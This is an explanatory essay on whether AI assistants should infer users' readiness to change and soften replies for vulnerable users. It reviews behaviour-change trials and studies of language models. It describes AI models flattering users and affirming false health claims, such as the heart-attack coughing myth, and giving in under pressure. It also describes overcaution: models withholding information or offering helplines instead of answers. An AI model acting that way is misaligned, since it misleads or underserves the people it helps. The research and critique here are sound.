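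It is unclear how much of this effect comes from stages. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, which describes a program for people with a rare skin condition, notes that the pooled studies tailored their materials on different combinations of past behavior, demographics and concepts from psychological theories, including stage. According to *Development of a Fully Automated, Web-Based, Tailored Intervention Promoting Regular Physical Activity*, Noar and colleagues found larger effects when programs used stage, self-efficacy, social support and the strategies people use to change, and when they used more than three concepts at once.

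This gives some support for including stage, but it comes from comparing different studies, and a research team that measures four or five things about each person may also write better materials. Programs that contacted people several times also did better, and extra contact could help whatever the messages contain.

Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) reached a similar result in *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change*, which covered 88 programs. The programs improved all four behaviors examined: smoking, exercise, diet and attendance at breast screening. Again, the outcome was behavior, and the overall figures don't separate the effect of stage from that of everything else the programs used. A later review of reviews, *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease*, lists this meta-analysis among those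 with nonactive controls, so it has the same problem as the clinic that mailed nothing to its second group.

The measured benefit of tailored messages can depend a lot on the comparison group. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, pooled 18 trials in people who had a long-term illness or were at risk of one. Tailored messages raised physical activity by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no messages, but by only 0.16 compared with general health information. (Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect.) Nearly half of the apparent benefit seems to come from sending people any information at all, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different trials.

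The remaining 0.16 reflects tailoring of every kind, including feedback on how active someone has been and messages that used the person's name. Hao and colleagues also found no strong evidence that programs built on particular theories of behavior change did better. An assistant could therefore help somewhat by remembering that a user has bad knees and walks to work, without inferring whether she is in the contemplation stage.

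### Project MATCH

Alcohol researchers tested matching on a much larger scale. By the late 1980s, many of them believed that treatment would work better if clinicians chose it according to the patient's characteristics, and in 1989 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, strongly recommended research on the question. This led to Project MATCH, a trial with 1,726 patients, whose investigators included Carlo DiClemente, co-developer of the stages of change.

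*Comments on Project MATCH* (1999) opens with a summary of the trial. The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three treatments:

- **Twelve-Step Facilitation:** 12 sessions that prepared patients to take part in Alcoholics Anonymous.
- **Cognitive-behavioral therapy:** 12 sessions that taught skills for avoiding relapse.
- **Motivational Enhancement Therapy:** four sessions that tried to strengthen the patient's own motivation and commitment to change.

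If readiness should guide treatment, drinkers who are not ready to change ought to do relatively well with the motivational therapy and relatively badly with lessons in skills they don't want to use.

All three groups improved, from about 25 drinking days a month to fewer than six. There was no untreated group, so nobody can say how much of this improvement the therapies caused. The Project MATCH Research Group (1997) reported in *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity* that only one of the ten patient characteristics it tested first, the severity of psychiatric problems, showed a clear matching effect.

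Matching treatment to readiness had a weaker effect. At the end of the first year's follow-up, less motivated outpatients had more days without alcohol if they had received the motivational therapy rather than cognitive-behavioral therapy. But the effect was not consistent across the year, and the researchers did not list it as a confirmed match.

A British group, the UKATT Research Team, then tried to reproduce it. *UK Alcohol Treatment Trial* compared the same motivational therapy with a treatment that helped clients build a supportive social network. The team scored the readiness of the 742 clients both as a stage and as a position on a continuous scale. Neither score helped to predict which treatment would suit a client. Of more than a hundred statistical tests for matches of various kinds, only two were significant. Both involved another measure of motivation, and both showed the opposite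 of the expected pattern, with less motivated clients doing slightly better in the social treatment. The team attributed these two results to chance.

The strongest match in the American trial involved outpatients whose friends and family encouraged drinking. Three years after treatment, these outpatients were abstinent on 83% of days if they had received the twelve-step treatment and on 66% if they had received the motivational therapy. The British team looked for a similar pattern with its social treatment and didn't find one.

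*Project MATCH three-year drinking outcomes* (1998) did find, however, that readiness to change and self-efficacy were the strongest predictors of how much patients would be drinking. A system that measured readiness well could therefore give a fair guess about who would succeed without showing what to do differently for the others. These trials don't support having an assistant act on a readiness score just because the score predicts outcomes.

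Frederick Glaser objected in *Comments on Project MATCH* that the study had assigned patients to treatments at random instead of matching them. Random assignment is a sound way to test whether one characteristic should determine treatment, but it doesn't test the judgment of a clinician who weighs several characteristics at once. The patients had also all entered treatment, so the trials are less informative about someone who mentions his drinking in passing while asking a chatbot for help with a cover letter.

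### People who seem unready

Cahill, Lancaster and Green concluded from their review that the evidence does not support reserving advice and encouragement to quit for smokers who appear to be in the preparation or action stage. In a summary, Fogleman advises family doctors to counsel smokers however ready they seem.

An assistant that followed the stages would instead make Marta wait for her plan until her quit date was a day closer.

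Some smokers who seem unready to quit respond to direct help. *Effectiveness of advice from physician and nurse on smoking cessation stage* reports on 358 Taiwanese male smokers who attended a health screening program. Among men who began in precontemplation, 21.4% of those advised by a doctor and nurse had reached the action stage by the follow-up, compared with 5.5% of the control group and 4.5% of those given a leaflet. These percentages come from small subgroups, but an assistant that advised only smokers who seemed prepared to quit would not have advised these men.

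*The Pap smear screening as an occasion for smoking cessation* reports evidence on the other side, from an Italian trial in which midwives counseled women who smoked. The counseling helped women in the preparation stage quit. But among women in the precontemplation stage, those who received counseling quit less often than the control group, and the researchers suggested that a self-help booklet might be enough for them. Unwanted advice may have put these women off, or the result may be a chance finding from dividing the trial into subgroups. The researchers' suggestion would still give every smoker some information about quitting.

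Digital programs may also do little to move people who aren't ready to change. In *A Personalized Mobile Cessation Intervention to Promote Smokers From the Preparation Stage*, a trial with 722 Chinese smokers, personalized messages made people in the preparation stage more likely to quit but did not measurably move people out of the two earlier stages. This is a reason to expect less from the messages, but it isn't evidence that withholding practical advice would have worked better.

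A strict readiness rule can also exclude nearly everyone. *The protocol for the Be Our Ally Beat Smoking (BOABS) study* describes a plan to recruit Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander smokers in remote Australia who were ready to quit within about 30 days. Very few qualified, though many more were interested in quitting, so the researchers asked their supervisors for permission to relax the rule. An assistant with the same threshold would turn away the same people, and there would be nobody to notice how few qualified.

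### From leaflets to conversations

The designer of an assistant could object that most of this evidence is about materials sent by mail. If a researcher measures someone's stage in March and a leaflet arrives in April, the person may have changed her mind in between. An assistant reads every message from the user and can adjust its next reply.

Frequent reassessment might well help, but the evidence is too mixed to count on it. Krebs and colleagues found that programs which reassessed people before giving new feedback kept more of their effect over time than programs based on a single assessment. But *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* reports that another meta-analysis, of programs delivered over the web, found no such advantage. In that analysis, the programs that reassessed people mostly dealt with chronic illness and had longer follow-ups, so the comparison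 was somewhat biased against them.

The counseling trials are a closer comparison because a counselor, like an assistant, can respond immediately to what a smoker says, whether or not the session follows a stage model. If listening helps, it presumably helped in both versions of the counseling, and adding the stages made no detectable difference. When Marta mentions that her husband smokes in the kitchen, a good counselor talks about that, and an assistant can do the same without assigning her to a stage. The trials are therefore evidence against inferring a stage and choosing help by it, but not against paying attention to the user.

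In Columbus, researchers asked homeowners directly what they had decided, whereas an assistant that infers stages has to guess from messages about something else. If matching help to a stage adds little even when people report their own stage, it is unlikely to add more when an assistant has to guess it.

A trial could settle much of this. Researchers would give two groups of smokers the same model and the same guidance on quitting, but only one group's version would estimate the user's stage and act on it. They would keep the number and length of the conversations equal and check who was still not smoking six months later. Stage matching would also have to outperform a version, given to a third group, that briefly covers both the reasons to quit and the first practical steps, as the combined video did for radon testing.

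## How much to challenge or comfort a vulnerable user

The most common adaptation doesn't depend on stages. When a user seems fragile, the assistant becomes gentler and holds back difficult matters. This challenges the user less, and it can seem safe when the assistant has only a vague idea of how the user is doing. But it changes both tone and content, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

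### A false belief about heart attacks

Suppose a user named Victor writes that his father died of a heart attack three weeks ago. He has since read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack, and he can't forgive himself for not knowing it then. He adds that his own blood pressure is high, so at least he knows what to do if it happens to him.

The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of its research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. According to the summary, most models call this a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response."

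A reply that softens only the tone could begin with Victor's father and say that many grieving people search for the thing they should have done. It would then tell Victor that coughing would not have stopped the heart attack, so he didn't miss a chance to save his father that way, and that he should call an ambulance at once if he ever has chest pain. The correction is probably the most comforting part of the reply, because it removes a reason for his guilt.

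A reply that softens the facts could open with the same condolences, then say that some people do find the technique helpful, that Victor couldn't have known about it, and that it's good he feels more prepared now. This sounds kind, but it confirms that he might have saved his father and leaves him with a plan that could delay the ambulance.

An assistant could also offer sympathy and never mention coughing. Every sentence of that reply might be true, but Victor would still cough if his chest hurt. To judge whether the content has changed, it is better to consider what he would do next than to check the reply for false statements. By that test, the assistant can safely put the sympathy first, keep the correction short and leave out survival statistics he didn't ask for.

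Withholding information is sometimes right. Ruth is better off without a calorie target because she has a history of barely eating. But her case only justifies withholding that kind of information from people with that kind of history. Victor's sadness is no reason to think the truth about coughing would harm him.

### Preparing patients for hard memories

The most careful tests of holding back with vulnerable people come from therapists who treat post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the main treatments, patients return to their worst memories. In prolonged exposure, they recount the memories repeatedly and approach things that remind them of the trauma. In eye-movement desensitization and reprocessing (EMDR), they recall the memories while following a moving target with their eyes. Some clinicians doubt that people who were abused as children can tolerate this right away. Like Judith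 Herman, they want to help these patients become safer and more stable first.

One form of preparation is Skills Training in Affective and Interpersonal Regulation (STAIR), usually eight sessions on managing strong feelings and getting along with other people. In 2010, a trial led by the psychologist Marylene Cloitre seemed to show that this training was worth delaying exposure therapy for. Her team assigned 104 women with PTSD from childhood abuse to skills training followed by exposure, supportive counseling followed by exposure, or skills training followed by counseling.

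Right after treatment, the programs did not differ significantly in how many women still had PTSD. But over the next six months, 55% of the women who had skills training before exposure stayed free of the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those who had counseling before exposure. The dropout rate was 15% in the skills training program and 39% in the counseling program.

In 2016, Ad de Jongh and colleagues disputed the need for preparation in a critique of the treatment guidelines. Van Vliet, Huntjens and colleagues (2021), in *Phase-based treatment versus immediate trauma-focused treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder*, repeat the main objection to Cloitre's trial, that nobody in it started exposure right away. The women in the comparison group also waited eight sessions, during which they received counseling that deliberately avoided both skills training and traumatic memories. Of the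 13 who dropped out of that group, nine left during the counseling, before they reached the exposure that was supposed to be too hard for them.

Two Dutch trials made the missing comparison in patients with PTSD from childhood abuse. In *Effect of Prolonged Exposure, intensified Prolonged Exposure and STAIR+Prolonged Exposure*, Oprel, Hoeboer and colleagues (2021) assigned 149 patients to 16 weekly sessions of exposure, a faster course with 12 sessions in the first month, or eight sessions of skills training followed by eight of exposure. Van Vliet and colleagues assigned 121 patients to start 16 sessions of EMDR either immediately or after eight sessions of skills training.

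| Trial | Treatment | No longer met the criteria for PTSD | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oprel and colleagues | Weekly exposure at once | 48% | 29% |
| Oprel and colleagues | Intensive exposure at once | 59% | 27% |
| Oprel and colleagues | Skills training, then exposure | 58% | 18% |
| Van Vliet and colleagues | EMDR at once | 67% | 17% |
| Van Vliet and colleagues | Skills training, then EMDR | 69% | 23% |

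None of these differences within a trial is statistically significant. Patients in every group improved substantially, and symptom severity did not differ significantly between groups at the last follow-up, a year after the start in one trial and six months after treatment in the other. In Oprel and colleagues' trial, 43% of patients had been severely suicidal in the previous month, yet serious setbacks were rare. One hospital stay after a suicide attempt was linked to weekly exposure, and one to the program that began with skills training.

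Teaching skills before starting EMDR delayed patients' improvement in van Vliet and colleagues' trial. Patients who started EMDR at once reported fewer PTSD symptoms and fewer problems with other people within eight sessions. Those who began with skills training did not improve on either measure until their EMDR began, although the training covered getting along with people. They caught up by the end. A later study, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder*, concluded that adding the skills training was not cost-effective.

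The drop-out figures are less clear. Ten people in van Vliet and colleagues' skills group quit before treatment began, compared with one in the immediate EMDR group, and the totals appear to include them. If so, only three patients left the skills program after it started, while ten left immediate EMDR. Those numbers are too small to prove anything, but together with the 18% in Oprel and colleagues' trial, they are consistent with the idea that preparation could help some people stay. Some patients may also have decided not to come after hearing they faced eight extra sessions.

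Defenders of preparation have a reasonable reply. Cloitre co-authored the trial with Oprel, and de Jongh co-authored the one with van Vliet, so each team included someone involved in the dispute. Oprel and colleagues offer two explanations for why their trial did not reproduce Cloitre's earlier result. Patients in the new comparison group got 16 sessions of exposure, whereas those in the old one got eight after their counseling. The earlier program also used a modified exposure therapy that tied the memories back to the skills patients had just learned. The Dutch patients who began with skills training did about as well as the others with half as many exposure sessions, which might matter to someone who dreads them.

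Skills training may also be worth having for its own sake. According to *Enhanced Skills Training in Affective and Interpersonal Regulation (ESTAIR)*, which describes a newer version of the program, the original was meant to treat patients' trouble with emotions and relationships directly, alongside their PTSD. That is a good reason to offer the training to people who want it, but a much weaker reason to make them finish it before they can work on their memories.

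The two trials count against the common assumption that someone with a terrible history needs protection from hard subjects. They don't show that a chatbot should lead anyone through memories of abuse, because the patients had trained therapists and regular assessments, and both research teams excluded people at acute risk of suicide. But if a user who mentions childhood abuse asks what exposure therapy involves, the assistant should explain it plainly. Telling her to work on her coping skills first would steer her toward a longer course of treatment that, according to both trials, most people like her don't need.

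### A supportive tutor

Comfort can also help some people and do nothing for others. Around 2010, Sidney D'Mello, Art Graesser and colleagues tested this with AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as computer literacy through conversation. One version monitored students' answers, posture and faces for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and responded with encouragement. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from this version than from the ordinary tutor, but students who knew more did not benefit.

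The experiment partly supports adaptation, since the encouraging tutor helped the students who were struggling most. But how much a student already knew predicted who would benefit, and a teacher can find that out with a short quiz instead of reading faces. The tutor also added encouragement without removing any of the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a tutor gives a frustrated student easier questions or skips the hard chapter.

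### Training models to be warm

The distinction between tone and content is harder to build into a language model than to describe, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in a *Nature* article with the same title as the Oxford summary. They retrained five models, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound warmer.

For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers built training data from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in the voice of "someone's closest and most supportive friend." They were trying to change only the tone, so they told GPT-4o to preserve every fact and checked a sample of 50 rewritten replies.

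They then asked the original and the retrained models questions from four sets that cover general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and the average was 7.43. (The article's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.)

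When the researchers added a remark expressing the user's sadness to the same questions, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. Without a personal remark, the gap was 6.8 points in the preprint and 7.43 in the published article. Remarks expressing anger or happiness did not change the gap significantly, and it shrank to 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model.

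Warm models were also worse at correcting people. When a user offered a wrong answer, as Victor did, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion.

Any retraining can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was significant in 79% of the conditions tested. The warm models' shorter replies didn't explain the gap either. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

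Ordinary safety tests could easily miss this problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Unlike an adaptive assistant, the retrained models in the experiment were warm to everybody. An assistant that became warm only with sad users would spare everyone else the extra errors, but sad users were the group for whom warmth increased errors the most. How often such errors occur in practice is unknown. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining a disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare, and that companies may train their products more carefully. The models date from 2024.

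### Whether warmth itself was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, based on a retest on small models. They rebuilt the training material with almost ten times as many conversations and added a control the Oxford team had lacked, in which they retrained three models on ChatGPT's original replies without changing the tone.

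These neutral models also got worse, losing 2, 3 and 10 points on multiple-choice medical questions. The warm versions lost 3, 4 and 9 points, so warmth added almost nothing to the drop. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the tests, which were mostly single questions.

This criticism is fair because the cold control can't fully isolate the effect of warmth. If training a model to be terse makes it more careful, the comparison with cold models will make warmth look worse than it is. But Shi and colleagues retrained only models of about 8 billion parameters, while the Oxford team's cold control covered three larger models. Shi and colleagues also used a multiple-choice medical test, which leaves a model little room to be tactful, whereas the Oxford models answered in their own words.

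Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the Oxford team's instructions to be warm, its score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. The same instructions halved a small Llama model's score on medical reasoning, though they improved its score on mathematics. GPT-4o-mini did best on general knowledge when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. So warmth probably causes some errors, but how many depends on the model, the task and how the developer asks for it.

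The same researchers also tested how the original models, without retraining, answered factual questions accompanied by sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks. The small Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A user like Victor who asked which heart attack symptoms to watch for might get a helpline number rather than an answer. But on a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, both the retrained and the original models were more honest when the user was emotional.

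### Correcting course

Anthropic reported a related trade-off in its own products in December 2025. Its researchers took real conversations that users had shared with the company, in which older Claude models may have told people what they wanted to hear. They then had newer models continue these conversations from the middle. Changing direction at that point is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

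Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but the pushback sometimes felt excessive in testing. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus and thinks this probably explains Opus's lower score.

That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by training two versions of one model. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the researchers hadn't selected conversations in which the older model had clearly gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Opus 4.5 did very well when Anthropic tested it for sycophancy in conversations it had conducted from the start. The low score suggests that Opus may struggle in long conversations that have already gone wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how Opus would answer Victor's first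 message.

Opus 4.5 recovered far better when Anthropic ran the same sort of test on chats about mental health struggles, suicide and self-harm, responding appropriately 91% of the time. Evidently a model can learn to change direction with a very distressed user, at least when its developer has worked hard on the problem. Ordinary flattery and agreement, which are less alarming, seem to have been harder to fix.

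### Honest and kind at the same time

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model has to be cold to be accurate. If so, developers would have to trade accuracy against comfort. A simulated user pressured eight recent models over five messages. For example, a user worried about a performance review might press the model to help justify manipulated data. Another model then judged separately whether the assistant had given in and whether it had acknowledged the user's feelings.

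With a basic prompt, the models often gave in but were rarely cold. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64% of the scenarios about giving in, while xAI's Grok 4.6, the firmest, failed 26%. Grok also failed 26% of the scenarios about acknowledging feelings, but none of the others failed more than 5.5%. When models gave in, it was nearly always after the first reply, as the pressure built.

A prompt that put accuracy first made every model firmer but colder, and a company that measured only sycophancy would have missed the loss of warmth. Gemini's rate of giving in fell to 7%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first rate fell from 27% to 3% and the second rose from 1% to 15.5%.

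The researchers then tested a third prompt on four of the models. It kept the rules about holding a position and added guidance on recognizing what the user had disclosed. Gemini gave in 25% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 8%, and none of the four failed more than two of the 110 scenarios about feelings. The models were somewhat less firm than with the accuracy prompt, but much firmer than before and no colder.

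These rates don't apply to everyday chats, because the users were simulated and, when the researchers chose between two versions of a scenario, they preferred one that had already caused another model to fail. They also tuned the third prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, it shows that the conflict between warmth and accuracy depends partly on the model's instructions, and that developers can reduce it without sacrificing either.

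The third prompt was also the same for every user. It instructed the models to respond to whatever people disclosed, but not to judge how fragile someone was or to be less accurate with users who seemed vulnerable. A model following it would offer Victor condolences because he said his father had died, and would tell him the truth about coughing as it would any other user.

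## How well a language model can infer a user's stage

Suppose a smoker named Omar tells an assistant, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks." Luo and colleagues use this sentence to show that one message can fit several moods, and it also fits several stages. If the medication is meant to help Omar quit, he may have smoked his last cigarette ten days ago, which would put him in the action stage. He may still be smoking but have set a quit date for next week. Or he may have no intention of quitting and take the pills only because his wife picked up the prescription.

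Premise 3 says that an assistant can work out Omar's stage from whatever he happens to write.

### Reliability, validity and accuracy

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. If a model labels the same message four times, as "action" twice, "preparation" once and "contemplation" once, the label a user gets depends on chance, because neither the user nor the message has changed.

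A label is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A model might answer "action" every time a message mentions medication, because people who mention medication are usually doing something about their problem. The label would be perfectly reliable, but it would only measure whether a message mentions medication, and it would be wrong for the version of Omar who is humoring his wife.

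Accuracy is the share of a model's labels that match a reference answer, so it depends on where that answer comes from. Researchers can ask the user which stage they are in, have trained people label the transcript, or write a message to fit a chosen stage and treat that stage as correct.

Trained people often disagree. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with two years of counseling training rated individual counselor replies on how well they kept to the session's goal. Their agreement averaged 0.13, not far above the 0 expected by chance, while two automated judges agreed with each other at 0.73. These figures don't apply directly to users' stages because the ratings were of counselors, but they show why an accuracy score is hard to interpret when the human labelers disagree, and why agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

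### Hesitant users

Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published an early study in *The potential and limitations of large language models* (2024). They tested ChatGPT, Google Bard and Llama 2 on 25 scenarios that covered all five stages of change and problems such as inactivity, poor diet and substance dependency. According to the university's announcement, the models recognized users who had set goals and committed to acting, but not users who were resistant or ambivalent.

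This result is worse than it sounds, because a model could produce the same pattern by treating every user as ready to act, without recognizing anyone's stage. Stage matching would also change the replies to hesitant users most, since an ordinary assistant already gives practical advice to people who want it.

Chin's explanation is that people in different stages phrase their questions similarly. If she is right, better models will help only up to a point, because the message doesn't contain all the evidence needed to infer the user's stage.

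The study is a limited test of premise 3. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and the three chatbots are long out of date. The researchers also faulted the models for not telling resistant users about the consequences of their habits. Giving that information is stage-matched help, so this part of the result assumes premise 2.

Writing for a stage seems easier than recognizing one. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* describes MHC-Coach, a model that writes exercise messages for a stage the researchers specify. Two experts scored its messages 4.1 out of 5 for how well they matched the stage, compared with 3.5 for messages by human experts. For precontemplation, both scores were lower, at 3.1 for MHC-Coach and 2.2 for the human experts.

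A newer model has also had trouble with hesitant speech. In *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026) used recordings of motivational interviewing, a counseling style that uses questions and reflections to draw out a person's own reasons for change. Its counselors listen for "change talk", which favors changing, and "sustain talk", which favors carrying on as before. The researchers took 898 recorded remarks by college students discussing their drinking and used an audio version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to sort them into change talk, sustain talk or neither.

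The best audio-only method tested ran the model twelve times on each remark, with four different sets of instructions, and took the most common answer. That answer matched the human coders' 52.6% of the time, or 54.7% when the model was also given a transcript. Always answering "neither" would have matched 43.7% of the time.

Han and colleagues give two examples of the model's errors, which show how fine the distinctions are. In one, a client says, "I guess things were better for me back in my freshman year." The model tended to label such remarks as change talk, but coders usually count them as neither, because the speaker expresses no wish to change. In the other, a client says that drinking during the week "really messes with my classes the next day." The model tended to miss such remarks, which coders often count as change talk.

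An assistant would have the advantage of seeing the earlier conversation, whereas this model received each remark on its own. But an assistant would usually lack audio of the student's voice, and accuracy with transcripts alone was 50.7%.

Language models do much better on some related tasks. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) cites a study in which models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, while people averaged 56%. This is good evidence that models have learned a lot about how feelings work. But a fair test question contains enough information to answer it, and Omar's message doesn't contain enough to infer a stage.

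### How PUMA updates its estimate

A system could avoid committing to a stage after one message by keeping a probability for each stage and revising it as the conversation goes on. PUMA, the system by Luo and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. It starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible stage.
2. It predicts how its own last reply may have changed the user's stage.
3. It reads the user's new message and updates the belief.
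4. It predicts what each possible reply would do next, and picks one.

The update in the third step balances two demands. The new belief should stay close to what the system predicted, and it should favor stages that would explain the message. In symbols, PUMA looks for the belief q that minimizes

D(q ‖ p) − E_q[log p(o | s)]

Here p is the predicted belief, o is the message and s is a stage. The first term measures how far q has moved from the prediction. The second is the average, under q, of how well each stage explains the message. The belief that strikes this balance exactly is the one given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

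q(s) = p(s) × p(o | s) ÷ (the sum of p(s) × p(o | s) over all stages)

The system multiplies the predicted probability of each stage by the chance that someone in that stage would write this message, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the system initially rates Omar as probably in precontemplation or contemplation. It has just asked what he would gain by quitting. It predicts that this question will move a fifth of people in precontemplation to contemplation, and a quarter of people in contemplation to preparation. Omar then mentions his two weeks of medication.

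| Stage | Belief before | Predicted after the question | Chance of this message | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precontemplation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Contemplation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Preparation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Contemplation is now the best guess, but it is still probably wrong. Suppose Omar then says that he has thrown out his ashtrays and will quit on Monday, and that the chance of that message is 0.01 in precontemplation, 0.05 in contemplation and 0.40 in preparation. Ignoring any further movement between stages, the probability that he is in preparation rises to about 0.85. Most of the improvement comes from Omar more or less telling the system his stage.

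In the fourth step, PUMA chooses from 17 kinds of reply that counselors use, such as an open question, a reflection or a piece of information. Under the theory, the best replies would reduce uncertainty about the user and lead to an outcome the designers want. After Omar's first message, asking why he started the pills would be a good reply, because each version of Omar would answer differently. A plan for his first week without cigarettes would suit only one of them.

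The working system is less mathematical than this description, because Luo and colleagues carry out most of the steps by prompting a language model. In one prompt, they tell the model that it performs Bayesian updating and ask it to return a stage and a number for its uncertainty. In another, they ask it to name the single best kind of reply. The probabilities are therefore largely the model's guesses, and nobody has measured how often people in contemplation write messages like Omar's.

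The prompt also changes what the stages mean by instructing the model to treat tentative planning, with words such as "could", "should" or "I'll try", as preparation. That rule would put Omar in preparation if he wrote that he should probably cut down, whereas the University of Rhode Island's questions put Marta in contemplation even with a quit date 31 days away. A system can therefore match its own labels well without measuring the stages used in the smoking trials.

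### How often PUMA was right

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on annotated counseling sessions for 38 client profiles. The labels covered only precontemplation, contemplation and preparation, so no label fit someone who had already quit. Over 427 turns, PUMA identified the client's current stage correctly 68.9% of the time. A language model given the earlier conversation in one long prompt was correct 66.7% of the time, and CAMI, an earlier counseling system, was correct 50.4% of the time.

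PUMA's lead over the long prompt is about nine turns out of 427, which could easily be chance. Any model that reads the whole conversation seems able to achieve most of PUMA's accuracy. Both did much better than random guessing among three stages, which would be right a third of the time. However, always naming the most common stage could score higher than a third.

PUMA also forecast the client's stage at the next turn and was right 71.7% of the time. This is strange, because the forecast starts from PUMA's reading of the current stage, which was less accurate. The forecast may be more accurate because it relies on the usual course of a counseling session, in which clients move toward preparation. That would help much less in an ordinary chat about medication, which has no usual course.

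These forecasts improved from 61.3% in the first few turns of a conversation to 75.7% after the tenth. PUMA had also received earlier material about each client before the scoring began. An assistant has far less information about a user who asks only one question.

On a second dataset of 133 motivational interviewing transcripts, PUMA was 63.9% accurate, compared with 60.2% for the best long prompt on a larger model. This is evidence that the method carries over to other material, but the labels were change talk, sustain talk and neutral talk, so the result doesn't directly measure how well PUMA would recognize stages in those conversations. On this dataset, the forecasts were less accurate than the readings, at 53.2%, as one would expect if people go back and forth between these kinds of talk.

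PUMA ran on small models with about 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model would probably do better, but it is hard to guess by how much, since some of the errors must come from messages that fit more than one stage and from labels that another coder would have chosen differently.

### Clients made of software

PUMA's most impressive results came from conversations with simulated clients. The clients all began in precontemplation, and PUMA moved 75.9% of them to preparation when it ran on one model and 83.0% when it ran on another. The best competing system moved 52% and 59%.

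The reported percentages are consistent with a group of 29 simulated clients, so small differences mean little. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of PUMA that scores possible replies, the share of clients who reached the preparation stage fell from 75.9% to 62.1%, a drop of four clients.

The simulator also defines what counts as progress. Each client has a written profile of beliefs, motivations and plans they would accept. The program compares the counselor's replies with the sentences in this profile, and the client moves from precontemplation to contemplation once the counselor has touched on 30% of them. The client then reaches preparation when a running readiness score reaches a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Mentioning an acceptable plan for the first time adds 0.5 to the score, so one well-chosen suggestion can be enough for some clients.

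Real people are more stubborn than simulated clients. Omar could hear all his own reasons for quitting, agree with them, and still smoke. The simulator has rules for moving clients forward through the stages but none for moving them back. Much of what premise 1 was supposed to establish is therefore built into the simulator.

A simulated client's stage may also be easier to infer than a real client's. *GenAI for Social Work Field Education* (2026) describes a training simulator whose instructions give stock phrases for different stages. A client in precontemplation insists "I'm fine", and one who is putting off a decision talks about changing "at some point". PUMA's simulator is subtler because it doesn't let clients name their stage, but the model that writes their lines is still given that stage.

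One sample conversation suggests that PUMA did well by doing things a counselor could do without knowing the client's stage. In it, a parent who smokes is afraid to give an inhaler to a child with asthma. Two competing systems spent most of their 20 turns asking how the parent felt. PUMA asked what information would help, explained that such inhalers are generally safe when used as prescribed, and then turned to secondhand smoke. By the eighth turn, the parent was asking for help quitting.

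Luo and colleagues say the simulator is for comparing systems and is not direct evidence of clinical benefit. It doesn't show whether PUMA could infer the stage of people who hadn't come for counseling, whether its replies would change their behavior, or whether any change would last. Whether an assistant should steer people toward a stage its designers prefer is a separate question.

### The same call, four times

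PUMA always uses its model's most likely output, so it should produce the same label whenever it is given the same conversation. This consistency doesn't make the label more likely to be true. Many assistants allow some randomness in their answers, so their assessments of a user can vary even when the conversation is the same.

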